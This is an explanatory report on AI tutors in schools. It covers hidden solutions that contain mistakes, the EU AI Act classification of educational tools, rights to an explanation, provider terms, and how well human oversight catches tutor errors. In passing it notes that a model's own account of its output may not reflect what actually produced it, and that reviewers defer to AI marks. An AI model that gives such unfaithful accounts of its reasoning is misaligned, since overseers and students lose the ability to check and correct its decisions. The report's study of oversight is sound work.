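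The tutor writes nothing false until that last message. A quarter of £60 is £15, and everything else it wrote was a question. The mistake is in the choice of questions, which lead her to a method that the tutor never states. Because she carried out the method herself, she may remember it better than if she had only read it, if people learn methods by practising them, as is assumed in the argument for withholding.

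A pupil who knows how to reverse a discount would answer £80, and the tutor would mark her wrong. If she then asked to see the tutor's working, the limit would prevent it from showing her the line that contains its mistake.

Wrong hidden solutions were common when models were weaker. In an automated test by Gupta and colleagues, ChatGPT models got 85.5% of final answers right, while traditional rule-based tutors got all the same problems right. Current models do much better, but a tutor that gives millions of hints will still base some of them on wrong solutions.

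Withholding the solution may not make learners miss many more mistakes, because they catch so few anyway. At the detection rate in the statistics study, they would miss 17 of every 20 errors in full explanations, so they could miss at most three more if the tutor gave only hints. Withholding the solution makes a bigger difference when a parent or teacher looks over the conversation. Many adults would recognise "add 25% back" as a mistake, but they may see nothing wrong with a question about 25% of £60.

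Some mistakes do little damage. In a second experiment by Kumar and colleagues, people who saw explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers learned less than those who saw correct explanations, but more than those who saw only correct answers. This result is less reassuring for the jacket problem, because the arithmetic in 60 × 1.25 = 75 is correct but the method is wrong.

### Designs that ease the conflict

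One solution is to let the pupil test her answer without showing her any working. Before the tutor comments on £75, it could ask her to take 25% off and see whether £60 is left. This check doesn't reveal the correct answer, and it exposes the mistake in the hidden stored answer as well as hers. The maker should make the software stop and flag the exercise when the stored answer fails this test, because a model with £75 in its prompt might explain the result away. There may be no such test for an essay or a proof.

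The Microsoft experiment supports showing the full solution after an attempt, and England's standards allow it. By then the pupil has practised and has her own answer to compare. The solution shown must also be the one behind the hints. If the tutor writes a new explanation at the end, it may use a correct method even though the hints came from a wrong one. The maker can avoid this by having the tutor save the solution before the first hint, draw the hints from it and then display the saved text. The pupil still won't know how the model arrived at that solution, but she and her teacher can check what the hints were based on.

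A pupil who can't start a problem needs help before she attempts it, so the tutor could show her the full solution to a similar one. If a coat costs £90 after a 10% discount, its original price was 90 / 0.9 = £100, and she can confirm this by taking 10% off £100. Having checked the method, she could use it on the jacket. OpenAI suggests a similar request for study mode, in which a student asks for one example and then a problem to try herself. English schools would have to use such examples sparingly, since the standards also discourage complete worked examples by default. A tutor could first ask the pupil what she understands, and offer one if her reply shows that she is stuck.

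The maker can also hide the solution from pupils but let teachers open it at any time, so that teachers can correct the £75 figure before any pupil receives a hint.

None of these studies justifies withholding the reasons for a course recommendation, since a student gains nothing from guessing why a tool recommended the lower course.

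## How the law and provider terms classify educational AI

A student whose school places her in the lower mathematics course on an AI tool's recommendation may want a fuller explanation than the one on the screen. In the EU, her right to one depends partly on how the law classifies the tool. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk. Companies may still sell high-risk systems, but they must meet requirements on accuracy, risk and human oversight (a person's ability to see, correct or stop a system's output).

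Annex III of the Act lists many of these uses, and its third point covers education. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, explain how to apply the list and give examples of tools that are and aren't high-risk. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but national authorities are expected to follow them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

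Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that no final version existed yet on 20 November 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt one by the end of the year, so the examples below could still change.

### The maker's stated purpose

The test starts with the system's intended purpose, which is the use that its provider (here, the tutor's maker) states in instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documents. Makers therefore have some control over how the law classifies their products. For example, a tutor sold only for practice has a different intended purpose from one sold for placing students in courses.

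Under the European Commission's draft, a clause that excludes high-risk uses does not settle how a product is classified if its examples or marketing promote those uses. If a company's terms forbid schools from using tutor scores to place students, but its sales page shows a head teacher doing so, the tutor's purpose would include placement. Likewise, Lumi Tutor's description of its service as "an educational aid" would help only if the rest of the company's material is consistent with it.

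The draft is stricter about general-purpose systems. If a company presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the chatbot's purpose includes those uses. This applies especially when the chatbot can do those tasks and the company could foresee that people would try to use it for them.

A school can also change a tool's legal classification. If it buys a practice tutor and repurposes it to choose who enters the advanced class, the school may take on the legal duties of a provider. It is less clear what happens when a teacher only looks at tutor scores while writing reports. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when such a change of purpose makes someone a provider.

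### Four educational uses

The second step is to compare the intended purpose with the four uses in point 3 of Annex III:

- (a) deciding who gets access or admission to an educational institution or programme, or assigning people to one
- (b) evaluating learning outcomes
- (c) assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to access
- (d) monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

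The European Commission reads "educational institution" broadly, to include private, online and adult education. It also applies point (a) to courses within a school, so software that assigns students to mathematics courses is covered. It reads point (d) more narrowly, so a tool that monitors students during an exam is high-risk, but one that checks their homework for plagiarism is not.

For tutors, (b) matters most. The draft distinguishes summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which helps a student improve while still learning. Only systems that contribute to summative evaluation are high-risk under (b). The table shows how the draft classifies several tools.

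| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor that gives personalised feedback and guidance | No | It supports learning and makes no final decision about the student's path |
| Language app that a student chooses to use | No | Her school doesn't require it, and it leads to no recognised certificate |
| Pronunciation tool | No | Students use the feedback to improve, and teachers don't use it for grades |
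| Learning assistant that writes a report after each unit | Yes, under (b) | The teacher uses the reports to help decide final grades |
| System that proposes marks for tests | Yes, under (b) | The tests count towards a final evaluation |
| Placement tool that recommends a class level to teachers | Yes, under (c) | The school uses it to determine the student's level |
| Tool that recommends courses to students | No | It works from interests and goals that students enter, and the school doesn't use it |

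The learning assistant and the ordinary tutor may write much the same feedback, but they fall into different categories because the teacher uses the assistant's reports when deciding grades.

The draft isn't entirely consistent about tools that choose what a student does next. It puts adaptive systems that adjust the difficulty of course material outside the high-risk class. But it also mentions recommending remedial modules as one use of an evaluation under (b), and it applies (c) to systems that determine the most suitable "training module" for a student. One way to reconcile these passages is to treat changes within a course as practice and moves between courses as placement. "Module" could refer to either, so a definition would make the final version more useful.

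### Four exemptions, and how profiling removes them

A tool with one of the four educational uses can still fall outside the high-risk class if it meets any one of the conditions in Article 6(3) of the Act. The draft gives an educational example of each condition.

1. The tool performs a narrow procedural task. For example, it calculates a final grade from marks that a student has already received. If a mark of 60 counts for 40% and a mark of 75 for 60%, the result is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 75 = 69.
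2. It improves the result of a completed human activity. A program could check an exam that a teacher has written for ambiguous wording, without changing what the exam tests.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. A program could flag a teacher who suddenly starts giving low grades for work she used to grade highly, and a person would then investigate.
4. It performs a preparatory task. A program could suggest questions for a teacher to use when she assesses whether a student is ready for a course.

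The Commission wants authorities to interpret these conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect people's rights. All four depend on the idea that the tool doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. General information that helps an adviser can be preparatory, but a specific recommendation about a case, such as "This student should take the lower course", cannot, even if an adviser reads it before she decides.

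The maker decides for itself whether an exemption applies, but it has to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. An authority can later reject that assessment and can fine a maker that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

A system that performs profiling cannot be exempt. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance, behaviour or interests. According to the draft, educational systems will often do this. In one of its examples, even software that assigns children to schools by home address and siblings' attendance counts as profiling. The exemptions are therefore most useful for tools that handle files, exam papers or completed marks, and least useful for tools that judge a particular student.

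One of the draft's examples is hard to reconcile with this rule. A human supervisor suspects a student of cheating during an online test and asks an AI system to confirm it. The system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that her behaviour is consistent with cheating. The draft exempts this system because it improves the result of a completed human activity. But a suspicion is hardly a completed assessment, and evaluating a student's behaviour from her personal data looks like profiling. A maker would be unwise to rely on this example before the guidelines are final.

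### Human approval and combined modules

Under the draft, whether a tool is high-risk depends on its purpose. A tool for placing students has the same purpose whether or not an adviser approves each placement. Many makers of advice tools emphasise that a person makes the final decision, but this doesn't by itself take a tool out of the high-risk class. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk tools.

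The adviser's role can still be evidence about what the tool does. If she assesses the student herself and the tool only puts the files in order, the tool's task may be preparatory. But adding an approval button to a tool that recommends a course doesn't change the tool's task. The draft treats placement systems as high-risk even though teachers may override their recommendations, because a bad system can misclassify students and limit what they go on to learn.

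The same class therefore applies whether or not the tool influences the adviser. A maker has to classify its product before selling it, when nobody can yet measure its effect on advisers. If human approval were enough for an exemption, any maker could avoid the rules by adding a sentence to its instructions that requires such approval. The classification could still seem unfair to schools that review recommendations carefully.

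A maker can't get the exemption for narrow procedural tasks by dividing a tool into parts. Suppose one module reads marks from scanned tests, a second counts the fraction errors, a third compares the student with earlier ones and a fourth writes "Take the lower course." The first module might qualify for the exemption if it stood alone. But the four modules together shape the recommendation, so the draft treats them as one system and the first module loses the exemption. The exemption would apply to a separate program that only indexed the school's files and supplied nothing that influenced a student's case.

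### A practice tutor, a mastery score and a course recommendation

A tutor that helps with the jacket problem, and that its maker sells only for practice, is not high-risk. It comments on the pupil's work without determining her grade, so it falls under none of the four educational uses and needs no exemption. Accuracy doesn't affect the classification, so a tutor that wrongly told every pupil the jacket originally cost £75 would be in the same class as one that never made a mistake. The Act does require users to be told that they are interacting with an AI system, but this doesn't help a pupil check the tutor's steps. According to Legal 500, that duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

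Suppose the tutor calculates a mastery score and opens the next unit when a pupil gets nine questions out of ten right. If the score only determines which exercises she sees, the tutor resembles the adaptive systems that the draft does not classify as high-risk. The tutor falls under (b) if the maker also offers the score for use in final grades, and under (c) if the maker offers it for choosing pupils for the advanced class.

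The exemption for narrow procedural tasks probably wouldn't apply in those cases. The grade calculator in the draft combines existing marks, whereas the tutor assesses the pupil's answers itself. The score is also an automated evaluation of the pupil's performance, which is profiling.

Whether the course recommendation tool is high-risk depends mostly on who uses it. If a student enters her interests and goals into a tool she found herself, the tool is probably not high-risk. If her school uses the tool to advise its staff, it is high-risk under (c). If the software enrols her in the lower course automatically, it also falls under (a).

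A tool is harder to classify if the school supplies it and it reads the student's marked tests, but it shows its recommendation only to her. In the draft's example of a low-risk recommendation tool, students supply the information and the school doesn't use the system. The first condition is not met here, and it is doubtful that the second is. A cautious maker would treat this tool as high-risk.

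The Act might not cover a program that follows a simple rule written by a person, such as the earlier example that recommends the lower course to anyone with three or more fraction errors. The Act applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude programs that only execute rules people have defined. The student could end up in the same course for the same stated reason, but the Act's duties wouldn't apply.

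### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Its recitals mention delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national enforcement arrangements. The updated timetable in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) confirms the new date.

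A system already on the market by then comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A placement tool sold to private colleges before December 2027 could therefore remain outside the duties for years if its maker doesn't change the design significantly. Makers of language-model tools may find that difficult because suppliers often replace the models. Whether a new model counts as a significant design change could become important.

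### What explanation a student can demand

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure systems. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to explain clearly what role the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were.

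The student would ask her school, not the tool's maker, to explain the course placement. The school might have to explain that the tool recommended the lower course, and that an adviser reviewed the recommendation and gave most weight to the fraction errors. A student using a practice tutor has no right to such an explanation, because the tutor isn't high-risk and makes no decision about her.

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, which doesn't list Article 86 among the provisions with a later date, so this right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so a family would probably find it hard to use Article 86 before then.

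The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people rights that predate the AI Act and apply whether or not a system is classed as high-risk. The AI Act leaves these rights in place, according to a provision in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, allowing them only in limited cases, such as with explicit consent. Article 15 lets a person ask whether an organisation has made such a decision about her and obtain meaningful information about the logic involved.

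A score can count as a "solely" automated decision even if an adviser makes the final one. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank had refused someone a loan after a German credit agency, SCHUFA, supplied a low score. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise, the person could have struggled to get an explanation from anyone, because the bank didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

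By analogy with *SCHUFA*, a course recommendation could be an automated decision if the adviser usually follows it. But *SCHUFA* was about credit, and a court would still have to find that being placed in the lower course significantly affects the student. That seems more likely if the placement keeps her from taking later courses than if she can move up after a month.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficient. The Court suggested that explaining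 how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

The credit agency had also claimed trade secret protection. The Court held that a company making this claim has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. A maker that wants to keep its system prompt secret therefore can't settle the question just by calling the prompt confidential.

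### Could a model's own account be enough?

Suppose the school answers the student's request by sending her the tool's text: "We recommend the lower course because of errors with fractions." This is short and easy to understand, but it may not meet the requirement that an explanation describe the procedure actually applied.

A model's account of its own output is weak evidence about the procedure that produced it, as the tests with planted hints showed. Suppose an adviser's remark about free places decided the recommendation. The sentence about fractions would then be a poor explanation in law, even if every statement about the student were true, because she is asking how her data was used.

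A longer chain of thought wouldn't solve this. It could omit the same remark, and the Court doesn't want every step anyway.

The school could give a better explanation by testing the tool in the way the Court suggested. Suppose it runs the student's case 20 times in each of three versions:

| Information given to the tool | Times it recommends the lower course |
|---|---|
| The original case | 18 of 20 |
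| The fraction errors removed | 17 of 20 |
| The adviser's remark removed | 6 of 20 |

The remark about available places evidently influenced the recommendation much more than the fraction errors did. The school could now write: "The tool recommended the lower course mainly because an adviser had noted that places were available. Without that note, it would usually have recommended the higher course." The student can use this explanation to object, since the availability of places has nothing to do with her ability.

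This method works only if the maker has kept the exact input to the tool, including the system prompt, and the version of the model that produced the recommendation. If the maker has since replaced the model, new runs show only how the replacement behaves. Removing facts one at a time can also miss effects that depend on a combination of facts. The remark might matter only for students with several errors, in which case the school should also test the two together.

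The model's text could still form part of a lawful explanation if a person checked it against such tests. The school would also have to explain how its adviser used the recommendation, since the model has no access to that information. Simple written rules make decisions about people easier to explain, because the rule itself is the procedure. They have this advantage even where a language model would predict more accurately.

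### US guidance on AI in schools

US federal law has no direct counterpart to Article 86 for schools. In a July 2025 letter, the Department of Education advised schools and other federal grant recipients that they may spend grant money on AI for teaching materials, tutoring, and college and career advice, as long as they follow existing law. The letter also lists principles for responsible use, including that educators should lead and that tools should be transparent and explainable.

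These principles apply to both practice tutors and advising tools. Unlike the AI Act, the letter doesn't sort tools into classes with different duties. "Explainable" could mean anything from a readable summary to a tested account of what changed the output, and a school would have to decide which it needs.

An older law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, lets parents inspect their child's education records and ask the school to correct inaccurate ones. If the course recommendation is in the student's record, her mother could see it and have a wrongly recorded test mark corrected. But she couldn't use this procedure to overturn the school's judgement about the right course, and the law doesn't entitle her to an explanation of how the tool weighed the mark.

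### What the model companies' terms require

Many makers of tutors use models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and have to follow those companies' terms as well as the law.

OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including education, without human review. Its consumer terms of December 2024 go further and forbid using output about a person for any purpose that could have a legal or material impact on that person. They list educational decisions among the examples. A teacher would break those terms if she used a personal ChatGPT account to ask which of her students belong in the lower course and acted on the answer.

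Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 has special requirements for consumer-facing uses of AI in academic testing, accreditation and admissions. A qualified professional must review advice or decisions that affect individuals before they become final, and the organisation must disclose that it uses AI. But the policy describes this category mainly in terms of admissions tests, language and professional exams, and bodies that accredit institutions, so it isn't obvious that placing a student in one of her own school's mathematics courses would count.

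Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI forbids automated decisions without human supervision in high-risk areas when they materially harm people's rights. Its examples of these areas include employment, healthcare and housing, but not education. Since these are only examples, the rule may still apply to school placements, but the wording doesn't make this clear.

Companies revise these terms often, so a school should check the version that governs its own contract. Meeting the terms doesn't settle how the law classifies a tool. An adviser's review could satisfy OpenAI's usage policy and still leave the placement tool in the high-risk class, because the EU draft requires review but doesn't exempt a tool that has it. The terms also aren't designed to give students an explanation. They are agreements between a company and its customers, and the student placed in the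 lower course may not be a party to them.

### A comparison from medicine

US medical law gives more weight to whether a professional can check a recommendation. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exemption in its guidance on clinical decision support software, which it revised in January 2026.

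The software has to meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as the output of a heart monitor. It must work with the kind of medical information that professionals normally use. It must support a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. And it must let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

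The FDA recommends that makers meet the last condition by explaining in plain language what information the software uses, how its method works and what evidence supports it, and by identifying missing or unusual information about the patient. A list of model-written steps ending in "give this drug" would provide little of this. The doctor would need to know which facts about the patient mattered and what research connects them to the treatment. The FDA considers independent review unrealistic in emergencies because the doctor lacks time to examine this information.

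A course-placement tool that met this standard would show the adviser the student's marked test, the results of earlier students with similar marks and any gaps in the data. Under the EU draft, it would still be high-risk if it recommended a course to the school.

The US exemption covers software for health professionals, but not software that gives recommendations to patients. This distinction allows for patients being unable to check an explanation that a doctor could check. The same difficulty often applies to learners reading a tutor's steps.

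## What human oversight of a tutor can catch

Most mathematics teachers would see at once that adding 25% back doesn't undo a 25% discount, even if their pupils wouldn't, so having a person check the tutor is an obvious safeguard. How much that person catches depends on when they act, what they can see and how much else they have to read.

### When the person acts and what she sees

Schools and tutoring companies use at least four arrangements:

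| Arrangement | When the person acts | What she sees |
|---|---|---|
| Approving messages | Before the pupil reads each message | The draft and the conversation so far |
| Receiving suggestions | While she writes her own reply | The pupil's messages and some possible replies |
| Reading logs or alerts | After the pupil has read the message | A transcript, a summary or a flagged message |
| Reviewing a proposed mark | Before the mark counts | The student's work and the mark, perhaps with a reason |

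Suppose a language-model tutor writes the mistaken step "Now add the 25% back." A person who approves each message can delete this one before the pupil sees it, and a human tutor who receives it as a suggestion can ignore it. A teacher who reads the log on Friday can correct it only after the pupil has practised the wrong method. A teacher who reviews marks may never see the sentence, but she can restore the mark if the pupil's correct answer of £80 was marked wrong because of an error in the tutor's key.

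Teachers often see logs as summaries. Eedi, a British mathematics platform, gives them dashboards of pupils' misconceptions, effort and proficiency. If a tutor had taught a pupil to add the percentage back, such a dashboard would probably show that the pupil had a misconception about percentages, but not that it came from the tutor.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems, such as a school's placement tool. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the maker has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the necessary measures into the product or specify measures for the school to carry out. The person in charge must be able to:

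- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The maker has to enable all this "as appropriate and proportionate". The article doesn't set how many errors the overseer should catch or how long she should spend on each case. It requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, so one adviser could review a course placement alone.

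### Approving every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial of the strictest of the four arrangements, which Google and Eedi ran in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When pupils answered the first question of a unit wrongly, some got a pre-written hint. The others got a chat with either a human tutor or Google's LearnLM model supervised by a human tutor, chosen at random. The supervisor had to check each of the model's drafts and edit or replace any she would not have been happy to send as her own.

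The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The figure is 76.4% if it includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, often an emoji.

Of the supervisors' edits, 44% changed the pace of the conversation, typically to let a pupil move on once she had the answer. LearnLM tended to keep asking why the answer was right, and some pupils lost patience. A further 34% made a message clearer or more accurate in context, and 20% changed its tone. Supervisors therefore caught many problems that checking the mathematics would have missed.

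The tutors identified five factual errors in LearnLM's drafts. Two were about which option the pupil had chosen. In one case, LearnLM wrote that the pupil had answered "Certain", and the supervisor changed this to "Impossible". She could catch the mistake only because she could see the pupil's answer.

Five is a minimum, however, because after the trial the supervising tutors looked for errors only in the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten, not in the 2,691 they had approved. The count therefore leaves out any error that a supervisor missed. If the approved drafts contained errors at the same rate as the edited ones, the total would be about 20. The true number is probably lower, since the supervisors were trying to fix mistakes, but the trial can't confirm this.

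Pupils who had worked with supervised LearnLM got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those who had worked with a human tutor alone and 56.2% for those who had received a hint. The 95% interval for the 5.5-point difference between LearnLM and the human tutors runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so the two may be equally effective.

These results don't show how LearnLM would do without supervision, because no pupil used it that way. A typical session contained about eight drafts. If each had a 74.4% chance of approval, independently of the others, the chance that a tutor changed nothing in the whole session would be

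0.744⁸ ≈ 0.09.

Edits probably clustered in difficult sessions, so the real share of unedited sessions is likely higher. Even so, many of the conversations used to calculate the 66.2% included a teacher's changes. Without those changes, more pupils might have given up, and pupils would have seen the five known errors.

LearnLM was also given more information than most tutors get. Eedi's multiple-choice questions link each wrong option to a common misconception, and the prompt included the correct answer and the misconception behind the pupil's choice. A pupil who types in her own homework question provides neither. Google and Eedi consider the trial limited evidence about subjects that depend on interpretation, such as history and literature.

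### Suggestions to a human tutor

A human tutor who receives suggested replies still has to decide what to send. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a tool that suggests replies, with 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 in the southern United States. The pupils were behind in mathematics, and human tutors helped them through a chat service. Tutors with access to the tool could click a button to get three possible replies to a pupil's mistake. They could edit these replies, ignore them, ask for new ones or choose another teaching strategy.

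At the end of a session, pupils could take a short test to move on to the next lesson. They passed in 62% of sessions with ordinary tutors and 66% of sessions with tutors who had the tool. The best tutors' pupils gained little, but the pass rate rose from 56% to 65% for the tutors the company had rated lowest and from 61% to 68% for the least experienced.

Tutors with the tool more often asked pupils to explain their thinking and less often gave generic encouragement, which may explain the gain. Wang and colleagues found no significant improvement in end-of-year test scores, but the trial was unlikely to detect one because it lasted about seven weeks and pupils kept switching between tutors with and without the tool.

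In interviews, some tutors called the suggestions "too smart" and said they had to simplify them for their pupils. This is a form of oversight, because tutors have to think about what a suggestion means to reword it. But the main results cover teaching and learning, not how often tutors rejected mathematically wrong suggestions. The weaker tutors gained most, and they may also be the least able to spot a mistake. A tutor who isn't sure how to reverse a 25% decrease could pass on the wrong advice to "add 25% back" because the tool had helped her before.

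### Encouragement and checking

*AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a brief from Stanford's National Student Support Accelerator (NSSA), sorts tutoring models by how much human contact they keep. It finds strong evidence for human-led tutoring and emerging evidence for human tutors with AI support. It calls the model in which AI leads and a person steps in as needed "workable in design but unproven in effect". The Stanford SCALE Initiative's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* sums up the evidence as showing that adding human oversight helps engagement but not achievement.

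Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) reports on trials in which 355 children in grades 1 to 5 were given an AI reading tutor to use either alone or with a human tutor's support. The support added only one to four minutes of use a week. Of the children left to use the AI tutor alone, 40% to 47% never did. Reading achievement didn't improve. Carly Robinson, who led the research, said this doesn't necessarily mean that AI tutoring fails, because the children never came close to using it enough.

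According to NSSA's *Access is Not Enough*, the human tutors in these trials encouraged the children, solved technical problems and built rapport. None of this involves checking whether the AI tutor's explanations are right, so the trials provide little evidence of how many errors an overseer catches. A school that wants both encouragement and checking has to plan time for each.

### The arithmetic of attention

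Suppose each of 30 pupils sends a tutor 40 messages a week and gets a reply to each. A teacher who wants to read every reply has

30 × 40 = 1,200 replies to read.

At 20 seconds each, this takes 24,000 seconds, or 6 hours 40 minutes. With five such classes, she would need more than 33 hours a week.

At the Eedi trial's rate of 5 known errors in 3,617 drafts, she would read about 720 replies for every error, which takes four hours. If the trial's true total was nearer 20, she would meet an error about once an hour. Either way, nearly everything she reads is right, which makes it hard to keep looking for mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how people who monitor automated systems, for example in aviation, overlook problems the system fails to flag. How strong this tendency is seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

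Reading a random tenth of the replies, 120 in all, would take her 40 minutes. At the trial's error rate, the sample would have about a 15% chance of including even one error. If the tutor were wrong 5% of the time, the sample would include about six. A small sample can show that a tutor is bad, but it will probably miss the few mistakes a good tutor makes.

Alerts direct her attention to particular replies. Suppose 6 of the 1,200 replies contain an error, and the software flags 60 replies, including 4 of the 6. She can read the flagged replies in 20 minutes, and one in 15 will contain an error. The other two errors stay in the log unread, and she has no reason to look for them.

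Human oversight then depends on what triggers an alert. One option is to have several models mark the same work and send a person the cases where their marks differ. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) finds this cheap and effective for structured questions with one correct answer. For graded or holistic work, it was little better than choosing cases at random, so people have to mark everything or moderate the marks afterwards. The method also misses mistakes that all the models share, such as one copied from a stored answer.

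Approving messages live takes even more staff. After their trial, Google and Eedi ran a small simulation in which tutors took on a new chat every minute until they couldn't cope. They managed 2.3 chats at once on average when working alone and 3.5 when supervising LearnLM. If all 30 pupils in a class wanted help at once, the school would need about nine supervisors instead of 13 tutors. Each supervised chat also took longer, so the estimated number of chats per hour rose by only 16%, from 35.4 to 41.2.

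At 41.2 chats an hour, a supervisor has about 87 seconds for each chat. If a chat contains eight drafts, as in the trial, the supervisor has about 11 seconds to read each one and make any changes. This is enough time to notice an emoji or an impatient pupil, but not to check a proof or a long calculation.

### Reviewers who approve too readily

A high approval rate can mean that the drafts are good or that the reviewers are careless. If a quarter of the drafts have faults and a reviewer catches every one, she approves 75%. If half have faults and she catches half of those, she also approves 75%, but a third of the drafts she approves are faulty.

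*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,349 drafts of feedback on students' short answers, which 117 teachers could accept, edit or rewrite. The teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts unchanged, and about half of the teachers never edited one. When teachers did edit, they often simplified the feedback, cutting it from 48 words to 41 on average.

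Part of this rate may be justified. On this platform, the teacher marks the answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the model writes anything, so the draft is based on her judgement. Many teachers also reviewed only a few drafts. Borchers and colleagues didn't measure whether the accepted drafts were right, so their figures don't show how often teachers should have intervened.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside it stated which of the five answers were right, so the teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. For some teachers, the exercise had four right answers and deserved 8; for others, it had one and deserved 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the other half that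 an AI system had.

When a mark of 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points away from the fair one if the 5 came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if it came from the AI. Goulas and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of the AI label at 22%, although the raw averages differ by only about 14%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

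The larger problem may be that the teachers left much of the error uncorrected under either label. A teacher who left the harsh mark at 5 would have been 3 points out, and on average the teachers removed only about half of that error, even though the answers were already marked for them. The survey covered one exercise and no real student was waiting for a grade, so teachers might take more care in their own classes. But they would also have more to read there, and no list of right and wrong answers.

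A teacher who lets an AI mark stand when it is too harsh does the student more harm than one who lets an overly generous mark stand, at least if the mark decides who enters the higher course. The student marked too harshly may also be the only person with a reason to complain.

Under Article 14, overseers should be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, says in Monash University's *AI blind spot* that people need to see specifically how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong. Her team is developing training on this for teachers. A school could also test its own reviewers by planting known mistakes in the drafts and counting how many they catch, as long as it removes any they miss before pupils see the drafts.

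Reviewers sometimes overrule the AI. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), teaching assistants used a tool that judged undergraduates' essays and suggested comments. They adopted the AI's suggestions for about half of their feedback, but they reversed an average of 2.83 of its judgements per essay and reworded 806 comments after adopting them. The reversals show that the teaching assistants made their own decisions, but not that each decision was right.

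An AI draft can also help a human grader catch missed mistakes. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), teaching assistants reported that they would have given a lower grade after seeing the AI's draft feedback in 3.9% of submissions. One admitted to getting "lazy with grading" and said that the draft sometimes caught small mistakes in a long answer that looked right overall. Some of the lower grades would probably have been good corrections. But the Greek teachers were more willing to accept a harsh mark from an AI than from a colleague, so in other cases the teaching assistants may have deferred to a draft that was too strict.

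### What a reviewer needs

A teacher quoted in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) compares an AI grading tool to a new teaching assistant and says, "I still review and make final grading decisions." To review the grades properly, she needs more than the model's own explanation, because it may not reflect how the model reached the grade and can make a wrong judgement more convincing, even to trained tutors.

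A teacher reviewing a tutor's proposed marks needs the pupil's own work above all. If the tutor proposes zero marks for an answer of £75 and gives the reason "doesn't understand percentages", the pupil's page might show 60 / 0.75 = 80, followed by a slip in copying the answer into the box. The teacher could not learn this from the tutor's explanation alone.

A reference solution makes checking faster, but it has to come from a source other than the tutor. If the screen shows the tutor's stored answer of £75 as the correct one, a hurried teacher may mark the right answer, £80, as wrong. Model judges in the physics study had a similar weakness. Their clearest failure was anchoring on the reference material they received. A teacher can guard against this by working out the answer before looking at the key, at least once for each exercise.

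The course recommendation has no reference solution, so the adviser should study the student's record and write down her own choice before she sees the tool's. Suppose she disagrees with the tool about 20 of 100 students, then switches to its choice for 18 of them. The school should ask what she learned from the recommendations. If she can point to something she had overlooked, such as a test result, the tool has helped her; otherwise she is probably deferring to it.

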